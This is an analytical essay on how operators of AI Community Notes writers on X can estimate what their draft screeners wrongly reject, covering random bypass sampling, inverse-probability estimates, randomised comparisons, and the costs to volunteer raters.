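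A screener retrained on its own results has no such protection. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining a model only on accepted cases can push it as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even if the population never changes.

Their proof can be restated in terms of notes. Suppose raters would approve every draft, and nine in ten drafts use framing A while the rest use framing B. The screener has a single setting, which runs from no preference to a strong preference for B. Training on ratings for all drafts would set it to no preference. But if it starts with even a slight preference for B, it passes only the B drafts. Raters approve all of them, and retraining on those approvals moves the setting to the strongest preference for B. Throughout, the screener has 100 per cent precision and 10 per cent recall.

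Real screeners have many more settings, so the example proves what can happen without showing that it is common. As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assigning each rejected case a range of plausible outcomes and training the model against the worst case in that range. In their lending experiments, this worked almost as well as having every outcome. But the method requires a fairly narrow range, and an operator who has never had a rejected draft rated has little basis for choosing one.

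Training on outcomes from other sources also weakens the loop. X trains the Notable Post Model on whether a post received a Helpful note from any writer. If the model wrongly drops a post and a volunteer then writes a note on it that is rated Helpful, the mistake becomes a training example. This doesn't happen for dropped posts that no one else writes a note on.

### Notes that never get a verdict

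Even a note that passes the screen may get no verdict, because volunteers decide which notes to rate. This second selection makes the top row of the two-by-two table harder to interpret too. If half of the 8,981 posts had notes with too few ratings for a verdict, raters would have approved notes on 21 per cent of the remaining posts, compared with 10.5 per cent of all the posts.

Spence Purnell's June 2026 R Street study discusses this problem at length. Its simplest measure is the *display rate*, the share of all written notes that become Helpful. This was 18.0 per cent for AI notes and 8.9 per cent for human ones. Under this measure, a note that hardly anyone rated counts as a failure. Suppose two writers are equally good, and a fifth of each one's notes become Helpful once enough people have rated them. If 90 per cent of one writer's notes get enough ratings and only 45 per cent of the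 other's do, their display rates will be 18 and 9 per cent.

Exposure alone could produce a gap as large as the one between AI and human notes. Human notes received more ratings on average (about 81, compared with 55 for AI notes), which counts against this explanation, but a few very popular notes could account for the higher human average.

To separate quality from exposure, Purnell calculates a *verdict success rate*, which divides Helpful notes by all notes with a Helpful or Not Helpful verdict. AI notes again had a higher rate. The measure excludes notes that few people rated, but it also excludes notes that many people rated and disagreed about, which are failures in a bridging system. A writer with 10 Helpful notes, one Not Helpful note and 89 that split the raters would have a success rate of 91 per cent.

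The distinction matters for R Street's main recommendation. About 22,500 of the 31,464 AI notes had the status Needs More Ratings, but R Street classified only 7,040 of those as having too few ratings. It attributes the rest to a filter that blocks notes whose support comes mostly from one side. If so, more than two-thirds of the unresolved AI notes had failed to win enough support from both sides.

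R Street nevertheless projects that 6,193 of the 7,040 under-reviewed notes would become Helpful if people rated them, based on each writer's success rate among notes that received a verdict. That would more than double the 5,673 AI notes already displayed. R Street calls this projection conservative, but it seems much too high. If the under-reviewed notes did as well as all the other AI notes that either received a verdict or were blocked by the filter, about 26 per cent would become Helpful, or roughly 1,830 notes. Even this could be optimistic, since raters can skip notes they don't find useful.

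An operator can avoid both distortions by reporting the Helpful share twice, once for all submitted notes and once for those with at least ten ratings or a verdict. Estimates of recall need the same distinction, because raters might have approved a discarded draft if ten of them had seen it, but the post might have been too obscure to reach that many.

### When precision is enough

Many operators would reply that they care less about recall than about saving volunteers' time. They can measure how well a screen uses that time without knowing whether raters would have approved the drafts it rejected. R Street calculates that AI notes needed 304 ratings for every Helpful note, compared with 908 for human notes. Miller and colleagues report that a rating on one of the Community Writer's notes had a 29 per cent chance of going to a note that became Helpful, compared with 17 per cent for notes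 by top writers.

That is a good defence when the question is whether the notes shown to raters are worth their time. It is also fairly strong when other people can easily replace what the screen removes. Volunteers can write a note on any post on X, whatever the Community Writer decides. A group that uses the Habermas Machine has no comparable source of statements, so precision is weaker evidence that the screen served the group well.

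Precision is not enough for deciding how strict the screen should be. The 10.5 per cent is an average over all posts with submitted notes, but moving the threshold affects only drafts close to it. Suppose raters approve 3 per cent of the weakest 1,000 notes that pass and would approve 5 per cent of the best 1,000 that don't. Swapping the two groups would produce 20 more Helpful notes for about the same rating time, but the operator couldn't discover this from the average.

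A writer's past approval rate is also not enough to decide whose notes raters should see first. R Street proposes sending raters to notes by writers with high verdict success rates. This would probably save time at first, but new writers have no verdicts, so their notes would start at the back of the queue and have little chance of earning any. Established writers would then keep looking like the best available.

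An operator can use approvals to compare the recall of two screeners by randomly assigning half of a set of posts to each. Both halves contain about the same number of notes that raters would approve, so the operator can make the comparison without knowing that number. If a strict screener ends up with 473 Helpful notes and a lenient one with 600, the strict screener's recall is 79 per cent of the lenient one's. Since the lenient screener's recall can't exceed 100 per cent, the strict one must, apart from chance, have lost at least 21 per cent of the notes that raters would have approved.

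D'Amour describes a similar result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for bail decisions with and without AI advice. There, a randomised trial identifies the difference in accuracy despite the missing outcomes, provided that the outcome of each case doesn't depend on decisions about other cases. That condition holds only roughly on Community Notes, because the lenient screener's extra notes compete for the same raters and could lower the number of approvals in both halves.

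## Testing a screener with items it rejected

To measure a screener's recall, rather than only compare it with another screener's, an operator needs human ratings of drafts the screener rejected. The most direct way to get them is a *random bypass*, in which the operator randomly selects some rejected drafts and sends them to raters.

The method is familiar in fraud detection, where nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a talk about the payment company Stripe, Michael Manapat describes a fraud model that got much worse when the company retrained it a year after launch. He attributes most of the decline to the first model, which had blocked payments whose outcomes the company needed to train the new one. His remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments the model would block.

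No operator of an AI note writer seems to have published such a test. Miller and colleagues report no ratings of drafts that the Community Writer's checks rejected. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports that its AI note writer declined 29.0 per cent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence, but it doesn't report how raters would have judged notes on those posts. Manapat explains Stripe's method with invented figures, so his talk doesn't give the company's results either.

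### How a random bypass works

For the Community Writer, a bypass could have five steps:

1. When all the drafts for a post have failed, take the one that the system would have submitted with its rejectors switched off.
2. Give that draft a probability of bypassing the screen, which must be above zero, and let a random number decide whether to submit it.
3. Record the draft, its scores, the checks it failed, its probability and the decision, including for drafts that stay unsent.
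4. Let raters judge the submitted drafts under the same rules as any other note.
5. Count each approved draft as 1 divided by its probability.

If π_i is the probability for draft *i*, and y_i is 1 if raters approve the draft and 0 if they don't, the estimated number of lost approvals is

$$\hat{L} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where *S* is the set of drafts that went to raters. This is an *inverse-probability estimator*. A draft with a 1 per cent chance of selection stands for 100 drafts, itself included. A draft that raters would approve adds 1/π_i to the total with probability π_i, so it adds exactly 1 on average, and the estimate is right on average however the operator sets the probabilities.

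In June, 67,806 posts in the largest feed had a draft but no submitted note. Submitting one draft for 1 per cent of these posts would mean 678 notes, or about 24 a day, and at least 6,780 ratings. If raters approved seven of the notes, each would represent 100 posts, giving an estimate of 700 lost approvals. Another 946 posts did get a Helpful note, so recall would be 946 out of 1,646, or about 57 per cent.

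With only seven approvals, the 95 per cent interval for the approval rate runs from about 0.5 to 2.1 per cent, so recall could be anywhere from 40 to 74 per cent. That is still much narrower than the range of 1.4 to 100 per cent that the operator has without a bypass. The table shows what larger and smaller samples would achieve at about the same approval rate, using R Street's assumption of 1.5 minutes per rating.

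| Share of posts sampled | Notes sent | Approved | 95% interval for recall | Minimum rating time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68 | 1 | 15–84% | 17 hours |
| 1% | 678 | 7 | 40–74% | 170 hours |
| 5% | 3,390 | 35 | 49–65% | 850 hours |
| 10% | 6,781 | 70 | 52–63% | 1,700 hours |

A sample of 1 per cent of rejected items is a sensible start. An operator who wants more precision can keep sampling at that rate for five months instead of sending raters 5 per cent at once, but the result will then be an average across every version of the screener used in that time.

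### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Raters are more likely to have approved a draft that barely failed than one that failed badly. For the same reason, Manapat recommends letting through many payments just above the blocking score and very few that look most fraudulent. For notes, the operator could count a draft as close to the threshold if it failed only one check, or passed two of the Helpfulness Rejector's five runs.

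In an invented example, a tenth of the rejected drafts are close to the threshold, and they account for nearly four-fifths of the lost approvals. The operator can sample these drafts and the rest at the same rate, or split the 678 notes equally between the two groups.

| | Just below the threshold | Further below |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a rejected draft | 6,806 | 61,000 |
| Share raters would approve | 8% | 0.25% |
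| Notes in a uniform sample | 68 | 610 |
| Notes in an equal split | 339 | 339 |
| Drafts each note stands for in the equal split | 20 | 180 |

The true number of lost approvals is about 700 in this example. The standard error of the estimate is about 263 with uniform sampling and 193 with the equal split. The operator would have to send about 1,250 notes to match the equal split's precision with uniform sampling.

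The equal split depends on the screener ranking drafts roughly correctly. If raters would approve 1 per cent of drafts in each group, the standard error rises to about 340, which is worse than with uniform sampling. The estimate also becomes sensitive to rare events. If raters approve 27 notes from the group near the threshold, the estimated recall is 64, 57 or 51 per cent depending on whether they approve none, one or two from the other group. Manapat describes an extreme case from Stripe, where each payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through counted 10,000 times. The company's measured recall jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the 90-day window.

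An operator should therefore set a minimum sampling probability, such as 0.5 per cent, even for drafts that look hopeless. The minimum should be higher for framings that never pass, because a screener that misjudges a framing may score every draft that uses it far below the threshold. When the probabilities vary, the operator can estimate the uncertainty in recall by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating recall. Repeating this about 1,000 times shows how widely the estimates vary.

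The same sample can also be used to test any number of alternative thresholds or screeners, as long as every draft had some chance of reaching raters. It can be used to retrain the screener too, if each bypassed draft gets the same weight in training as in the estimate. This weakens the feedback loop in which a screener learns only from drafts it passed.

### Switching off early deletion

The operator has to switch off the Deletion Model for bypassed notes, because it can delete them before they have enough ratings to become Helpful. Suppose raters would approve seven of the 678 notes, but the model deletes three of them after unlucky early ratings. The estimate of lost approvals would then fall from 700 to 400, and the earlier checks' recall would seem to rise from 57 to 70 per cent.

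The Deletion Model itself is easier to test because human writers and other AI writers mostly leave their notes up. An operator can check which of those notes the model would have deleted and whether they later became Helpful. Miller and colleagues run this kind of simulation on past notes, but they use it to compare the quality of different writers.

Revisions should be off too, because a new version would compete with the bypassed note for ratings.

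Repeated attempts at the same post can make the estimate unreliable. Manapat warns that the estimator's results are sound only if the sampled events are independent, which card payments often aren't, because a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. He suggests allowing or blocking the whole checkout session. For notes, the operator should draw once per post and keep to the result, because failed posts can return in other feeds. The posts that lost the draw then provide a comparison. If the Community Writer later gets a Helpful note on 0.3 per cent of them, screening permanently loses Helpful notes on about 0.7 per cent of failed posts, not 1 per cent.

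Some bypassed notes will also get too few ratings, and the operator shouldn't count those as rejections. If 54 per cent got fewer than ten ratings, as with the unresolved notes in June, the operator would have to send almost 1,500 notes to get 678 with enough ratings. X could reduce the number needed by directing raters to the bypassed notes. It already gives its top writers' notes priority in the notifications that ask contributors for ratings.

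### What human-written notes can test

Volunteers can write notes on posts that the Community Writer drops, so their Helpful notes can be used to test its post selection independently, without showing raters anything extra.

In the largest feed, the Notable Post Model kept only 17 per cent of the posts but about three quarters of those with a Helpful human note. The feed's coverage of all such posts on X fell from 73.4 to 55.8 per cent. A post the model kept was about 15 times as likely to have a Helpful human note as a post it dropped. This is good evidence that the model can distinguish promising posts from others, which the approval rate of the submitted notes could not establish.

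The estimated loss of a quarter could be too high, because volunteers who see a good AI note may decide not to write their own. The posts that the model kept would then have fewer human notes, and the dropped posts would make up too large a share of the total. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out dropped posts that no volunteer noticed. Volunteers may overlook the same kinds of post as the model, especially in languages with few contributors.

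Human-written notes can't test the draft rejectors in this way. Suppose the system rejects its draft for a post and a volunteer then writes a note that becomes Helpful. The post deserved a note, but the AI draft may have used a bad source or missed the point, in which case the rejector was right. If no volunteer writes a note, that isn't evidence about the draft's quality either.

An operator can learn a little more by running the rejectors on recent human notes whose verdicts are known. If the Helpfulness Rejector would have blocked 40 per cent of the Helpful ones, that would be a serious warning that it also blocks good drafts. The result might not apply to AI drafts, however, which differ in length, tone and sources. Reviewers can also compare rejected drafts with Helpful human notes on the same posts. If a draft makes the same point from the same source, raters would probably have approved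 it.

The second notes that the Community Writer could submit on a random 10 per cent of posts don't test the rejectors either, because both drafts had already passed every check. The results can show whether the system is right to prefer CN Grok, and how many Helpful notes it loses by submitting one note instead of two. X could extend the feature to test the rejectors by randomly choosing some posts where every draft failed and submitting a failed draft anyway.

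### Designs that show raters fewer rejected drafts

A *random-draft comparison* tests whether the screener chooses better than chance. The operator submits the screener's choice for a random half of the test posts, and a draft picked at random from everything the system wrote for the other half. The Supernotes follow-up used a version of this design, and people preferred the jury's choice 61.5 per cent of the time. On a live platform, the operator would need about 1,000 posts in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 10.5 and 7 per cent. The design assumes that notes in both halves are equally likely to get enough ratings. It measures the screener's skill, but gives only a rough idea of how many good drafts the screener rejected.

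*Randomised thresholds* avoid sending raters the least promising drafts. The operator assigns each post a strict or lenient threshold at random and compares the approval rates. If the notes that pass the strict threshold do no better, the extra strictness only reduces the number of notes. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, found this pattern at a large American company that assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were stricter than others, but applicants invited to interview by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those invited by lenient ones. The design doesn't test drafts below the lenient threshold, so it would miss a framing that the screener scores badly on every post.

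Paid panels can rate any draft without involving volunteers or risking publication. Rating 678 drafts ten times each would cost about $2,500 at $15 an hour. Panel members first have to rate some divisive notes so that the model can place them on the main axis. Even then, they may judge differently from volunteers, who choose what to rate. Li and Bakker also warn of *demand effects*, in which participants respond partly to what they think the researchers expect. The operator can check for these differences by including notes that already have a verdict on X. If the panel approves twice as many of those notes as X's raters did, it is probably too generous to the rejected drafts as well.

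A panel can also serve as the first stage of a bypass. Suppose it likes 78 of the 678 sampled drafts. The operator sends X all 78 and a random tenth of the other 600, so volunteers see 138 notes instead of 678. The estimator still works if each of the 60 randomly chosen drafts counts ten times as much as before. A panel is also the better place to test posts that the writer declined for lack of evidence, since testing them means forcing the writer to draft notes without good sources.

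### Exploration in hiring

A bypass collects ratings of rejected drafts for measurement, but those ratings can also help a screener find good drafts it would otherwise miss. Li, Raymond and Bergman studied this possibility in hiring, using 88,666 job applications from 2016 to 2019. The company rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs, and nine in ten interviews did not lead to a hire.

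They compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models. A standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring model ranked applicants by the same kind of prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty, so of two applicants with the same prediction, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both models then learned from the results of their choices.

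| Who selects | Estimated share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model selected better and more varied candidates than the recruiters did. Its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the standard model's, but it selected almost six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. It also selected better candidates than a standard model with quotas for each group. This suggests that an operator might do better by adding an uncertainty bonus than by reserving places for particular framings.

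These results are estimates from old records rather than a live trial. The company had interviewed only some of the applicants the models chose, so the researchers inferred the other outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed. That works only if recruiters didn't act on useful information missing from the data. The assumption is plausible because recruiters never met applicants before deciding whom to interview, but they could see which university each applicant had attended, while the data recorded only its broad category. The models could also learn only from applicants the company had interviewed, which limited how widely the exploring model could search.

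Suppose a screener for notes predicts a helpfulness score of 0.33 for a draft in a familiar framing and 0.30 for one in an unfamiliar framing. Its typical error is 0.045 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A standard screener passes the familiar draft. If each draft's typical error is added to its score as a bonus, the scores become 0.375 and 0.39, and the unfamiliar draft goes to raters instead. If such drafts keep failing, the screener's predictions for them become more certain and the bonus shrinks.

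Exploration can't replace a random bypass, however. The exploring model always picks the same drafts when it has the same information, so many rejected drafts still have no chance of reaching raters, and the operator can't estimate how many of those were good. An operator can do both by using the exploration bonus to choose most notes and sending raters a small random sample of rejected drafts to measure recall.

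### What a bypass costs volunteers

A bypass can waste raters' time on notes that a model has good reason to reject. In the example, raters spend at least 170 hours and approve seven notes. They give about 970 ratings per Helpful note, compared with 304 for the AI notes in R Street's data. If each note attracted 55 ratings, the average for those AI notes, raters would spend about 930 hours. The operator can limit this time by withdrawing every unresolved audit note after the same number of ratings, such as 20, whether or not the ratings are favorable.

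The test would add little to the work volunteers already do. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in June, so 678 more would be an increase of 1.7 per cent. If each drew as many ratings as its other notes, the share of ratings on its notes that go to notes that become Helpful would fall from 29 to about 28.5 per cent. Manapat suggests that a company set a budget for the fraud it is willing to let through, such as $10,000 a month. A note operator could set a similar budget for the hours volunteers spend rating notes the screener rejected.

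The hours spent rating bypassed notes may not be the only drawback. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that only about 10 per cent of notes appear on posts, and that researchers know little about why people volunteer for work the public will probably never see. Miller and colleagues believe that rating a note that goes public is satisfying and may keep volunteers in the programme. If they are right, a large bypass could drive some people away. Volunteers would probably not notice 24 extra weak notes a day, but a 10 per cent sample would add about 240, which is harder to defend.

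Some drafts should never go to volunteers. The operator can exclude anything that an abuse classifier flags, and should publish the number excluded, because the recall estimate doesn't cover those drafts. False claims need more care, because a false note can spread in screenshots even if it isn't approved, and raters might approve it. Spending five minutes checking each audit note's source before submission would take about 56 hours a month. The reviewer should remove only false or unsupported drafts, and leave in those that just seem unlikely to succeed. Removing false drafts also makes the result more useful, because blocking a false note is correct even if raters would have approved it.

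Volunteers should also know about the test. Marking individual notes as rejected drafts would influence their ratings, but X could announce that a small share of notes come from an audit, let contributors opt out, and publish the results afterwards. Some rejected drafts could also go to Collaborative Notes, where contributors' suggestions might produce a better note even if the draft fails. The operator would have to base the recall estimate only on ratings of the original version.

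### Exempting audit notes from the quota

X's quota penalises writers for submitting notes their screener rejected, just as it penalises them for reserving submissions for neglected framings. Suppose a writer with a 20 per cent hit rate uses 24 of its 500 daily notes to audit its screener, and 1 per cent of those 24 become Helpful while 9 per cent become Not Helpful. Its hit rate falls to about 18.7 per cent and its limit to about 420 notes. A smaller writer could fare much worse, because a few recent Not Helpful verdicts can cut its limit to five notes a day.

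X could solve this with an audit flag. Its API already separates test notes, which aren't publicly visible, from ordinary submissions, according to X's developer guide. Raters would have to see audit notes, but X could leave them out of the hit rate, the limits on Not Helpful verdicts and the conditions for access to larger feeds. Audit notes rated Helpful shouldn't count in the writer's favour either.

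Without safeguards, writers would label their doubtful notes as audits to protect their hit rates. X can prevent this by running the lottery itself. A writer would register every rejected draft with the API, along with its score and the check it failed, and X would randomly choose which ones to publish for rating, up to a fixed share of the writer's submissions. The writer couldn't pick its most promising rejects, and outsiders could recalculate the recall estimate from the published selection probabilities and verdicts. X runs both the API and the Community Writer, so it could try this on its own drafts first.
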